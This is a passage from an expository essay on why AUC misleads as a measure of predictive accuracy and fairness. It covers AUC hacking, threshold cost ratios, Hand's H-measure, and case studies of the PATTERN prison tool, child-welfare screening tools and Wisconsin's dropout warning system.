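Howard (2017), in *The Effect of Sample Heterogeneity and Risk Categorization*, used the risk distributions of 224,771 convicted offenders in England and Wales to measure how the make-up of a sample affects predictive validity. For two risk tools, it could change predictive validity by 10% to 20% over chance. AUCs were higher in female subgroups whose scores varied widely, and lower in samples restricted to certain offences or sentences. A higher AUC for women than for men therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a tool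 assesses women better, because the women in the sample may simply have differed more from one another.

Howard also found that AUCs fell when a tool sorted people into only a few risk categories, especially if the categories were unequal in size. In the three-score example, merging 0.5 and 0.9 into one "high" band lowers the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77. If a developer reports the AUC of the detailed score but a judge sees only "low" or "high", the reported AUC is for a more informative score than the one the judge sees.

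These results qualify Baker and colleagues' claim that AUC values can safely be compared between data sets. They argue that 0.5 always means chance and that AUC, unlike accuracy, does not change with the base rate. The point about the base rate holds as long as the scores of positives and negatives each keep the same distribution. But populations seldom differ only in their base rates, and applying one AUC cutoff, such as 0.8, to all of them treats a difference between the people as a difference in the model.

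Medicine has the best data on how much AUCs vary, because researchers often test a model in hospitals other than the one where they developed it. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 469 models with at least one such test. A model's AUC typically varied by about 0.05 between settings. A model that averages 0.7 can therefore be expected to range from 0.6 to 0.8, and by the same arithmetic one that averages 0.8 would range from 0.7 to 0.9. Further studies in other hospitals cannot remove this uncertainty, because the AUC itself differs from one setting to another. van Leeuwen and colleagues instead recommend testing a model where doctors will use it, and updating it if necessary.

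Individual models can vary more. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of models that predict sudden kidney damage, includes one with an AUC of 0.72 where its developers built it, 0.58 in one outside group of patients and 0.80 in another. Someone who saw only the last result would have approved the model. Of the 13 studies the review compared, 11 did not report calibration, so a reader could not tell whether the scores were too high or too low for patients in a new hospital, let alone for one group of them.

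In the study of newborns, a model developed on two groups of infants had an AUC of 0.73, which the paper labels "acceptable". In a third group, the AUC was 0.65. The confidence intervals overlap, so part of the drop may be chance, but the drop is a reason not to rely on the first figure whether or not chance explains it.

### Too many results just above the line

Cutoffs can also distort the figures that researchers publish. One research team searched more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and extracted 306,888 AUC values, of which about a third were the ends of confidence intervals and the rest were estimates. A chart of the estimates should form a smooth hump if nobody was aiming for a particular value, but this one showed too many just above 0.7, too few just below 0.8, a jump just above 0.8 and another excess just above 0.9. The surplus over a smooth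 curve amounted to thousands of results.

The team attributes this mainly to "AUC hacking", in which researchers reanalyse their data or build many models until one passes a cutoff, then report that one. This need not be deliberate. Someone who tries another set of predictors after an AUC of 0.79 but stops after 0.81 may believe they are just improving the model.

Based on the standard error, a model with a true AUC of 0.76 has about a 16% chance of scoring above 0.80 by luck when tested on 50 positives and 450 negatives. If the developer makes five independent attempts and keeps the best, the chance rises to nearly 60%. Attempts on the same data are not independent, so the real chance would be lower, but repeated attempts can also fit the model to quirks of the sample, which inflates the AUC further.

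Journals may also prefer papers with higher AUCs, which would produce a surplus without any hacking. But editors are unlikely to be the whole cause, because the jump above 0.8 also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for the importance of their results. The search software also made some mistakes, such as counting a mention of the 0.8 cutoff as a result. Those mistakes would add values at exactly 0.80, and the surplus is above it, so removing them would make the jump larger. The search covered only abstracts, where authors tend to put their best figures, and it cannot identify which individual results are inflated.

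Baker and colleagues question how often people judge a model by a fixed AUC cutoff, since Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cited only one report that did so in education. The PubMed data suggest that the habit is common enough in medicine to be visible in the published literature. There is no comparable count for criminal justice, but similar caution is reasonable there because Desmarais and Singh found that a tool's developer or owner had carried out nearly a third of the studies they reviewed, and that tools performed significantly better in developers' studies than in independent ones.

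## How does choosing a model by AUC mislead its developers?

Developers who choose a model by AUC judge it partly on thresholds that nobody will use, and they can't learn from AUC what its error rates will be at the threshold in use. They usually tune many candidate models, keep the one with the highest AUC, report its AUC for each group, and then give the score to an agency that sets its own threshold. At each step they lose information that would help them notice a gap in error rates between groups.

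### From tuning to hand-over

Suppose developers are choosing between two risk models for a court. Both give negatives an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first gives positives an average of 1.19 with the same standard deviation, so its AUC is 0.80. The second gives positives an average of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 2, so its AUC is 0.79. The first has the higher AUC, so the developers choose it. The court can detain only a few people, so it sets the threshold at 2, where either model would wrongly flag about 2% of negatives. At that threshold, the chosen model finds 21% of positives, while the rejected one would have found 46%. The developers could have seen this difference in the two ROC curves but not in the AUCs.

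Close comparisons like this are common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that developers tend to improve a model in small steps, so they mostly compare models with similar curves, which are likely to cross. Hand cites an earlier comparison of classifiers on ten data sets, in which a single classifier had the highest curve throughout on only one of the ten.

A model whose ROC curve is higher everywhere can still make more errors of one kind at a given threshold. In *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*, Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020) compared a model based on one marter with a model based on two, using simulated patients, half of whom had the condition. The second marker raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.79. In their set-up, at a risk threshold of 20%, it lowers the FPR from 91% to 75% and the TPR from 98% to 96%. Many doctors would accept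 that exchange, but they couldn't tell from the rise in AUC that the new model misses more sick patients.

AUC computed separately for each group doesn't show whether one group's scores are higher than another's, which affects error rates at a shared threshold. Developers who compute group figures only for the model with the highest AUC also don't learn whether a candidate with an AUC 0.01 lower had a much smaller gap in error rates.

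When the developers hand over the model, the agency receives a score and some AUCs but no error rates, because nobody had a threshold at which to compute them. The agency may then pick a threshold that matches its budget or the number of places in a programme, but by then the developers have discarded the other candidate models. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues observe that people who dispute a threshold at this stage have to take the model itself for granted.

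In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a June 2026 editorial, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues say the same sequence is common in medicine. They object that optimising AUC treats all thresholds as equally relevant, whereas doctors work within a range that reflects how serious the disease is and what happens to the patient next. They would select models by performance within that range.

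### Higher AUC, lower accuracy

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use ten cases to show that the model with the higher AUC can make more mistakes. In the table, each row lists the same five positives (+) and five negatives (−) from the lowest score to the highest. The model flags every case to the right of the slash, which marks the threshold.

| Model | Cases in order of score | AUC | Correct decisions |
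|---|---|---|---|
| W | − − − + + / − − + + + | 0.84 | 6 of 10 |
| X | + − − − − / + + + + − | 0.64 | 8 of 10 |
| Y | − − − + − / + − + + + | 0.88 | 8 of 10 |
| Z | − − − − / + + + + − + | 0.84 | 9 of 10 |

Model W has an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 60%, while model X has an AUC of 0.64 and an accuracy of 80%. Model X makes only two mistakes, giving a positive the lowest score and a negative the highest. The misplaced positive is ranked below the negative in all five of its pairs, which lowers the AUC substantially but counts as only one wrong decision. Model W's misplaced cases are close to the threshold, where they misorder few pairs but produce four wrong decisions.

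This contrast depends on the threshold. If the developers lowered model W's threshold by two cases, it would also get 8 of 10 right, the most model X can get at any threshold. But the model with the higher AUC can still be less accurate when each model uses its best threshold. Model Y has a higher AUC than model Z, but its accuracy is at most 80%, while model Z's reaches 90%.

Across many models, a higher AUC tends to go with higher accuracy, but the relationship depends on the base rate. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues calculate the average AUC over all the rankings that would produce a given error rate. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, this average is 1 minus the error rate, so an error rate of 25% goes with an AUC of 0.75. If 90% of cases are negative, an error rate of only 5% goes with nearly the same AUC, 0.76. The calculation is a rough guide at best, because it unrealistically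 treats all misclassifications as equally likely, but it is enough to show that an AUC of 0.75 doesn't mean a model is 75% accurate.

Accuracy is not the right target either, because it weights all errors equally, and few courts would consider a wrongly detained defendant and a missed court date equally bad.

### The cost ratio behind a threshold

Any threshold implies a view about how bad the two kinds of error are relative to each other. Write P and N for the numbers of positives and negatives, and C_FN and C_FP for the costs of one false negative and one false positive. The total cost of the errors at a threshold is

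P × C_FN × (1 − TPR) + N × C_FP × FPR.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the TPR by a small amount, ΔTPR, and the FPR by ΔFPR. This saves P × C_FN × ΔTPR in missed positives and adds N × C_FP × ΔFPR in false alarms. It is worth continuing as long as the saving is larger than the addition, so at the best threshold the two are equal:

ΔTPR/ΔFPR = (N × C_FP)/(P × C_FN).

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. An agency that knows its costs can look for the point with the slope they imply, and anyone who knows the threshold can work out what costs would justify it.

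For group A in the earlier examples, with negatives averaging 0 and positives 1.19, the slope at a threshold of 1.19 is about 2. If 10% of defendants miss their court date, there are nine negatives for every positive, and by the formula, using this threshold amounts to treating a false negative as 4.4 times as bad as a false positive. If half of them miss it, using the same threshold amounts to treating a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative. A court that borrows a threshold from a place with a different base rate therefore weighs the two errors differently than that place does.

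(Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues print both formulas with the numbers of positives and negatives exchanged. At a base rate of 10%, their version would make a false positive 18 times as costly as a false negative, the opposite of the correct conclusion. Hand's derivation has the class sizes in the right places.)

When the score is a calibrated probability, flagging someone with risk r is worthwhile if r × C_FN is at least (1 − r) × C_FP. The threshold should therefore be C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), which depends only on the ratio of C_FP to C_FN. Verbakel and colleagues give the example of doctors who treat everyone with a risk of 10% or more. Their threshold implies that treating one patient who needs it justifies treating up to nine who don't.

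The common default threshold of 0.5 implies that false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which tests a training method meant to reduce disparities between intersectional groups, states this assumption when it adopts 0.5, but many developers leave it unstated. Cabitza and colleagues write that this cutoff rarely matches the trade-offs doctors make.

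An agency that sets its threshold to fill 50 places in a programme may never have considered how serious a false negative is compared with a false positive. Its decisions still imply a ratio between the two, which can differ between groups. Suppose that groups A and B both have a base rate of 10%, but group B's scores are 0.5 higher. A shared threshold of 1.19 then implies that a false negative is 4.4 times as serious as a false positive in group A but 8 times as serious in group B. Relative to a false negative, the agency in effect treats a false positive in group B as little more than half as serious as one in group A. The two ratios would match if group B's base rate were about 17%, in which case its higher scores would reflect a real difference in risk.

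### Hand's objection

Hand shows that AUC averages over all possible misclassification costs in a strange way. He accepts the aim of averaging, which people often defend as fairer because nobody knows the costs in advance.

For each cost ratio there is a best threshold, and therefore a lowest achievable cost. Developers who are unsure of the ratio could average this lowest cost over all possible ratios, giving more weight to the ones they find plausible. Hand proves that if the weights on the thresholds follow the distribution of the model's own scores, the result depends only on the AUC and the base rate p. With the two costs scaled to add up to 2,

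average lowest cost = 4 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − AUC).

This holds for a smooth ROC curve that never gets steeper from left to right.

The weights depend on the model rather than the problem. If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold for each cost ratio is a particular risk, and the ratio's weight depends on how many people the model puts at that risk. Suppose one model estimates nearly everybody's risk at between 5% and 15%. Its AUC then mostly reflects ratios at which a false negative is between 6 and 19 times as costly as a false positive. Another model for the same event puts most people at 1% and a few at 80%. Its AUC mostly reflects a ratio at which a false negative is 99 times as costly, with a little weight on one at which a false positive is four times as costly. But the harm of detaining someone wrongly doesn't depend on which model the developers try. Hand compares this to measuring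 people with rulers whose units depend on the person's height.

Hand's alternative, the *H-measure*, uses the same weights for every model. The original default, a Beta(2,2) distribution, gives the most weight to equal costs and less to more extreme cost ratios. Hand thinks researchers who know more about the costs should use their own weights but also report the default result so that others can compare. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) revised that default, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) were still answering questions about how to choose the weights.

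The main reply came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They point out that Hand's objection leaves the ranking interpretation of AUC untouched, and that it assumes people always choose the best threshold for their costs. In practice they may not know how, and the best threshold in the validation data may not be the best one in use. Flach and colleagues instead imagine someone who picks a random case, uses its score as the threshold and faces a cost ratio drawn at random. With the two classes weighted equally, the expected cost is then

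(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4,

with no weights that depend on the model. Defenders of AUC also dislike the H-measure because it needs a guess about the distribution of costs, according to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015).

The reply gives AUC a coherent interpretation, but one that assumes a user who sets the threshold without regard to the costs of errors. Under that assumption, even a perfect model has an expected cost of 1/4. A court or hospital that has thought about its errors at all does not set its threshold this way.

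Switching to the H-measure would not reveal a gap between groups either. It uses the best threshold for each cost ratio, so if developers compute it separately for each group, each gets its own best threshold. Groups A and B, which have the same base rate, would have identical H-measures as well as identical AUCs.

### Four reporting habits that hide a gap

Studies most often plot ROC curves without marking any thresholds. Verbakel and colleagues found 86 studies that tested a clinical prediction model on outside data. Of these, 52 showed ROC curves with no thresholds, 33 showed no curve, and only one marked several thresholds. A shift like the one between groups A and B would be invisible on a curve without thresholds.

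Verbakel and colleagues built a model to predict which men treated for testicular cancer still had tumour tissue in their lymph nodes and needed surgery. On 550 new patients, it had an AUC of 0.77 and an unremarkable ROC curve. Neither showed that at a risk threshold of 20%, which earlier research had suggested as reasonable, the model flagged 99% of the men who needed surgery but also 93% of those who didn't. The researchers prefer to plot the true positive rate and false positive rate as separate lines against the threshold.

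Some developers also choose the best threshold separately for each group during evaluation, even though the deployed system will use a shared one. Youden's index (TPR minus FPR) is highest at a threshold of 0.595 for group A and 1.095 for group B. At those thresholds, both groups have an FPR of 28% and a TPR of 72%, so the evaluation shows no gap. If the agency then applies 0.595 to everyone, group B's FPR rises to 46%.

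The effect can be large in real models. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *FYC*, studied detectors that tell real photographs of faces from AI-generated ones, using 329,309 test images and six groups defined by gender and skin tone. They measured the TPR and FPR gaps between the best and worst groups and used the larger of the two. For one detector, separate Youden thresholds cut the larger gap from 17.6 to 9.9 percentage points without changing the model's weights. For another, it rose slightly, from 9.6 to 9.9. The thresholds may not explain the whole difference, because the initial figures come from a published benchmark and the later ones from the researchers' own evaluation.

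Ezeakunne and colleagues propose deploying a separate threshold for each group, which is legitimate if the operator knows each person's group and may lawfully use it. The smaller gap is misleading only if someone quotes it for a system with a shared threshold. Youden's index also implies a cost ratio. The ROC curve has slope 1 where the index is largest, so by the formula above, the ratio of the cost of a false negative to that of a false positive equals the ratio of negatives to positives. Groups with different base rates therefore get different cost ratios, although nobody chose them.

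Developers can also make a gap look smaller by averaging it over all thresholds. The FPR gap between groups A and B is almost 20 points at its peak but averages only 5 points over thresholds from −4 to 6, the range that contains nearly all the scores. At most of those thresholds, the model flags nearly everybody or nearly nobody, so the two groups' FPRs can't differ much. Extending the range would lower the average further.

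Reporting each threshold separately, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* does, is more informative. The study retrained its model for nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on three data sets and compared its disparity at each threshold with an ordinary model's. On the Adult census data, the new method was never worse. On COMPAS, it helped from 0.2 to 0.9 but not at 0.1. An average over the thresholds would have hidden that exception from anyone planning to use a low one.

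The fourth habit is to search for a threshold where the gap vanishes and report that one. Developers can always find one by making the threshold extreme enough. At a threshold of 4, groups A and B differ by less than one point in both error rates, because the court would flag almost nobody. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), which tests ways of removing information about patients' sex from medical models, warns that extreme thresholds can shrink gaps in this way. It also finds that how training methods compared on equalized-odds gaps depended on the threshold.

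Less extreme searches can succeed by luck. In a group with 45 negatives and a true FPR of 20%, the estimated FPR has a standard error of 6 points, so someone who tries dozens of thresholds may well find one where a real gap seems to close. Developers can avoid this by fixing the threshold before they look at the test data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* states that the threshold was never tuned on the test set.

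### Opposite gaps at different thresholds

Developers who look for a small gap between groups are especially likely to be misled if they check only one kind of error. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tested FaceNet, a face-recognition model, on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. The model scores how similar two photographs are, and pairs that score above the threshold count as the same person. As the threshold rose, the FPR gap between groups fell towards 0, the FNR gap rose towards 1, and the accuracy gap fell from about 17 points to 7. A developer could therefore have reported that the disparity was shrinking or growing, depending on which gap they measured.

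This is weak evidence about real disparities. The collection has no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z). An FNR gap near 1 would mean that the model rejected nearly all the genuine matches in one group of initials and accepted nearly all of them in another, which is hard to believe. The paper's results are also inconsistent. One table describes the FNR gap as low and stable, and another lists a group with an accuracy of 90%, an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 3%, which is impossible because those error rates put accuracy between 95% and 97%.

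The direction of the result is nevertheless what one would expect if one group's scores are higher. Groups A and B show the pattern, and also its limits:

| Shared threshold | FPR gap, in points | FNR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.44 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 |

The FPR gap peaks at a threshold of 0.25, halfway between the two groups' average scores for negatives, and the FNR gap peaks at 1.44, halfway between their averages for positives. As the threshold rises, both gaps grow until 0.25. The FPR gap then shrinks while the FNR gap keeps growing until 1.44, after which both shrink. Many useful thresholds lie between the averages for negatives and positives, so developers who raise the threshold to reduce the FPR gap will often widen the FNR gap.

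As with groups A and B, an FPR gap can shrink in percentage points while growing as a ratio. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proves this for tools that count risk markers, such as items in a police record, and flag anyone with at least k of them. If heavier surveillance leaves more markers on the records of one group's negatives, while positives look the same in both groups, the ratio between the groups' FPRs grows exponentially with k. In one example, the FPRs are 1.1% and 14.8%, and a flag is about six times as likely to be right in the less-watched group, although the base rates are identical. An agency that raised such a threshold to spare innocent people would flag fewer of them in both groups, but a growing share of those still flagged would come from the group under heavier surveillance.

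## What happened when government risk tools were called neutral because of AUC?

In January 2020 the US Department of Justice called its new prison risk tool neutral because the group AUCs were nearly equal. Error rates later published by the department's research agency show that, among men who were not rearrested, the tool put Black men in its higher-risk group about twice as often as white men. Child-welfare and school agencies have also relied on AUC, but made weaker claims based on it. Some of the harm linked to their tools has other causes.

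### PATTERN, the federal prison tool

The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk assessment for everyone in federal prison. The resulting tool, PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison and similar factors. Men and women each have their own general scale, which predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years, and their own violent scale, which predicts only arrests for violence.

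Thresholds divide each scale into minimum, low, medium and high risk, and the threshold between low and medium matters most. Prisoners with an eligible offence earn ten days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes they complete. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn five more, or about 60 extra days a year.

PATTERN's developers cited AUC in its favor from the start. In 2019, according to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, they declared the tool "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the others' average. An AUC of 0.80 is 14% higher than one of 0.70, but it is also 50% further above the 0.50 expected by chance, and neither percentage shows how many fewer people the better tool would misclassify.

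In its January 2020 report, the Department of Justice used AUC to answer concerns about race in its risk tool, PATTERN. On the men's general scale, the AUC was 0.81 for white prisoners and 0.78 for both African-American and Hispanic prisoners. The department took these "nearly equal" figures as evidence that PATTERN was "a neutral assessment tool". It also removed two factors that might carry racial bias, age at first arrest and voluntary surrender to prison, and the AUCs hardly changed. It said that a risk tool cannot correct for outside biases that lead to higher recidivism.

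Within two years the department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, was more cautious. Its *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) calls AUC "less useful" for judging a tool's accuracy in practice and notes that AUC gives no information about the accuracy of the high-risk label. For example, the violent scales had AUCs well above 0.70, but only 20% to 30% of the people they rated medium or high risk had a violent rearrest.

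Critics of AUC can also make mistakes when they infer error rates from it. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues estimated that a violent scale with an AUC of about 0.77 would misclassify around 7.5% of people in the average case. At the threshold between low and medium, the men's violent scale had a false positive rate of 36% and a false negative rate of 24%. Since 17% of the men were rearrested for violence, these rates mean the scale misclassified about 34% of them.

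### Moving the thresholds

The developers had justified PATTERN's thresholds as multiples of the base rate. One version set the high-risk threshold on the general scale at 1.66 times the base rate, and the next version set it at 1.5 times. But the National Institute of Justice found that the share of prisoners in each category stayed about the same while the multiples changed. It concluded that the developers had apparently chosen the multiples to produce the shares they wanted. When its consultants rebuilt the tool in 2021 to correct coding errors, they chose thresholds that reproduced those shares.

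In April 2022 the attorney general changed the thresholds on the general scales, raising the start of medium risk for men from 33 points to 40. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues quote the department's explanation that the change would partly "help mitigate the effects of various racial and ethnic disparities". The change could not affect the AUC of the full score, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

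The error rates did change. The FPR was 36% under the old threshold, among men released in the 2017 fiscal year, and 29% under the new one, among men released in the 2019 fiscal year. The FNR rose from 20% to 30%. These are different groups of men, but their average scores were within a point of each other, so most of the difference probably comes from the threshold.

The violent scales kept their old thresholds, and a prisoner must be at minimum or low risk on both scales to earn the extra credit. The share of men in the higher-risk group because of the violent scale alone was 1.3% in the 2016 and 2017 releases and 4.5% in the 2019 releases, with the new general thresholds. Some men who benefited from the new general thresholds therefore still could not earn the credit because of the violent scale.

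### Equal AUCs beside unequal error rates

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. They left prison before PATTERN came into use, so researchers calculated their scores from records. These are the results for men on the general scale, counting medium and high risk as positive:

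| Men | AUC | Base rate | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.80 | 43% | 19% | 37% | 72% |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 42% | 23% | 39% | 66% |
| Black | 0.75 | 50% | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| Native American | 0.73 | 72% | 41% | 25% | 83% |
| Asian | 0.86 | 28% | 12% | 37% | 67% |

Black and Hispanic men have nearly the same AUC, but the FPR is 41% for Black men and 23% for Hispanic men. The AUCs for Black and white men are further apart than they were in 2020, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. AUC therefore indicates that the scale ranks Black men somewhat less accurately, but it does not show that Black men with no rearrest are twice as likely to lose the extra credit.

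The review also lists how many men in each category went on to be rearrested, which is enough to calculate the error rates at all three thresholds:

| Threshold between | FPR, white men | FPR, Black men | FNR, white men | FNR, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and low | 69% | 93% | 5% | 1% |
| Low and medium | 19% | 41% | 37% | 23% |
| Medium and high | 6% | 15% | 65% | 55% |

At every threshold, Black men have a higher FPR and a lower FNR than white men, the pattern that an upward shift in their scores produces. In cross-group AUCs (xAUCs) calculated from the same counts, with ties counting half, a rearrested Black man scores higher than a white man with no rearrest in 84% of pairs, but a rearrested white man scores higher than a Black man with no rearrest in only 63%. If the department had calculated xAUCs in 2020 instead of group AUCs, it would have had difficulty calling the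 tool neutral.

Among men with no rearrest who complete programmes all year, Black men would lose about 13 more days a year than white men on average if the general scale alone decided the credit. This figure comes from Chouldechova's calculation, which multiplies the 60 extra days by the 22-point gap in false positive rates.

The AUCs are closest between the sexes, at 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women on their general scales. Yet the false positive rate is 29% for men and 11% for women, and the false negative rate is 30% for men and 64% for women. Men and women have different scales and thresholds, so this comparison does not test a shared threshold.

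### How much of the gap is a defect?

The National Institute of Justice answers that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when base rates differ. It also cites the argument that gaps in false positive rates often reflect the populations more than the algorithm. It tests instead whether people from different groups with the same score are rearrested equally often, which is the looser version of calibration within groups.

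Different base rates explain only part of the FPR gap between Black and white men. If Black men had the same PPV and FNR as white men, their FPR would be 25% by Chouldechova's identity, given their base rate of 50%. Their actual FPR was 41%.

The scale also fails the agency's own test. In every category, Black men were rearrested less often than white men:

| Category | White men rearrested | Black men rearrested |
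|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% |
| Low | 32% | 30% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% |
| High | 80% | 76% |

The agency found that Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be rearrested than white men with the same score. Their odds of rearrest were 0.71 times those of white men. In another of the agency's models, each extra point raises the odds of rearrest by about 6%, so the scale rates Black men roughly six points too high relative to white men.

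For a rough estimate of how overprediction affects the error rates, suppose the 1,911 Black men in the medium category who were not rearrested are spread evenly over its 15 points. Taking six points off Black men's scores would move about 760 of these men below the threshold and cut the FPR for Black men from 41% to about 30%. Their FNR would rise from 23% to about 35%, close to the 37% for white men. Overprediction therefore accounts for about half of the FPR gap, and the rest comes from the higher base rate and the weaker ranking.

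The overprediction grew over time. The 2021 review found no significant overprediction for Black men released in 2014 and 2015, then 2% for those released in 2016 and 3% for those released in 2017. Group AUCs barely showed this kind of disparity, which the agency now calls its leading concern about PATTERN.

Error rates can be just as misleading about the cause. Native American men have the same FPR as Black men and nearly the same FNR, but the scale *underpredicts* their risk. At a given score, they were 12.5 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than white men, and more than half of those rated minimum or low risk were rearrested. Raising their scores to make them accurate would also raise their FPR.

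The same conflict affects Black men on the violent scale. At a given score, they were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be rearrested for violence, even though their higher FPR (47%, compared with 29% for white men) might suggest that their scores are too high. Correcting the scores would widen the FPR gap. Leaving them alone would keep the gap smaller, but the same score would still correspond to different rearrest risks for different groups.

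Among female prisoners with the same score on the general scale, Black women were 7.9 points less likely to be rearrested than white women. This difference shows up only in the calibration test. The scale appears to treat the two groups alike by AUC, which is 0.78 for both, and by FPR, which is 13% for Black women and 11% for white women.

All these results depend on rearrest as the outcome. If police are quicker to arrest Black men for the same conduct, the true overprediction is larger than 6.6 points. In 2020 the Department of Justice considered using convictions instead, but estimated that about half the reconviction data was missing. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to obtain better data. Until it has that data, improving the AUC or the thresholds can't show how much of the recorded difference comes from policing.

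Some errors came from staff scoring prisoners by hand rather than from the model or its labels. When the bureau checked its November 2020 population, the risk level that staff had recorded differed from a computer's calculation for more than 20% of prisoners. The reviews' AUCs would not reflect these errors, because they use scores that researchers calculate from the records.

### Child welfare: AUCs by race, but no error rates

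Some child-welfare agencies use risk tools when they receive a report that a child may be neglected. The tool estimates how likely it is that the child will be removed from home within a set period, and a call screener considers the score in deciding whether to investigate. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues examined three such tools:

| Tool | Reported AUC | Children removed from home |
|---|---|---|
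| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | 0.76 overall; 0.77 for non-Black and 0.74 for Black children | about 1 in 8 |
| Los Angeles County, California | 0.83 | 13.8% |
| Douglas County, Colorado | 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the type of model | probably about 10% |

The developers in Allegheny County concluded that their tool was "slightly better at predicting outcomes for non-black children than for black ...", and did not claim that it was neutral. In Los Angeles, the developers used AUC to choose their model and then calculated AUCs by race to evaluate its fairness. All three projects also used other measures.

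The statement about Allegheny is accurate as a description of ranking, but it is compatible with very different decisions. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the threshold gives non-Black children an FPR of 10%. The table compares two possibilities for Black children, both with an AUC of 0.74:

| | AUC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black children | 0.77 | 10% | 41% |
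| Black children, no shift | 0.74 | 10% | 36% |
| Black children, scores half a standard deviation higher | 0.74 | 22% | 55% |

Without a shift, the tool mainly fails by missing a few more Black children who will later be removed. With the shift, it misses fewer of them but flags more than twice as large a share of the Black families whose children will stay at home. The two cases need different remedies, and a county cannot determine from the AUCs which case applies.

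The overall AUC can also make a tool look better than it is when removals are rare. Under the same assumptions, a tool with Los Angeles's AUC of 0.83 and an FPR of 10% would find 53% of the children later removed. Out of 1,000 referrals, it would flag 73 children who were later removed and 86 who were not, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues do not report error rates by race at the score bands screeners see. Their evidence shows that AUCs by race are an inadequate check, but not that any of the three tools had a large error-rate gap. They note that some of these tools' bands have changed over time, so an error rate measured under the old bands might no longer apply.

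Label bias is a separate problem. The label here is removal, which is a decision by the child-welfare system and not the same as harm to a child. If officials are quicker to remove Black children than other children in similar circumstances, neither AUCs nor error rates will reveal it. Analyzing thresholds therefore cannot answer critics who object to the tools because of discrimination in the system.

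### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts whether students leaving middle school will graduate from high school on time. Schools see a score and a colour for each student: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high. The model uses test scores, disciplinary records, eligibility for cheaper school lunches and race.

Its developer used AUC to select the model, according to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, but also advised weighing the consequences of different errors in context. The state made no claim of neutrality comparable to the Justice Department's. The case shows that a tool can predict well by the usual measures and still fail the students it labels.

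An investigation published in 2023 by the news organisation The Markup found that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. The Markup's *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023) repeats this finding. According to Privacy International's summary, *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students.

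Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe these gaps as differences in FPR, which would mean the gaps are measured among students who graduated on time. If so, the gap between Black and white students is nearly twice as large as the gap between Black and white men on PATTERN's general scale.

The three-quarters figure is a share of the students the system flagged. When few students fail to graduate on time, most flags can be wrong even if the model ranks students well, as in the Los Angeles example.

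The use of race in the model could explain part of the FPR gap. In the simplest case, a model adds the same number of points to every Black student's score, which leaves the AUC within that group unchanged. If Black students' recorded graduation rate is lower than other students', the overall AUC may rise, so developers who select models by AUC would favour the change. Wisconsin's model may use race in a more complicated way. Removing race would not necessarily make the scores fairer, since it made the diabetes model of Corbett-Davies and colleagues less well calibrated.

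The state's Department of Public Instruction defended the system in a statement that PBS Wisconsin quoted in May 2023, when the system was still in use. The department said the predictions draw on the past "in order to change course in the present". This defence is reasonable in principle, because a false positive does little harm if it brings a student extra tutoring, and a school might accept many false positives to reach one student who needs help.

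The evidence does not show that students received that benefit. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data and found that it predicted individual outcomes accurately, by AUC and other measures, but had no effect on graduation rates. The Markup reported that educators had received little training in using the system and that its high-risk labels stigmatised students.

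Neither AUC nor error rates at the threshold could have revealed this failure, because even a perfect prediction helps keep a student in school only if someone acts on it and the action works. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues take the result as a sign that help aimed at individual students achieves little while the inequities behind dropping out remain. It is also possible that many schools never acted on the warnings, given how little training they had.

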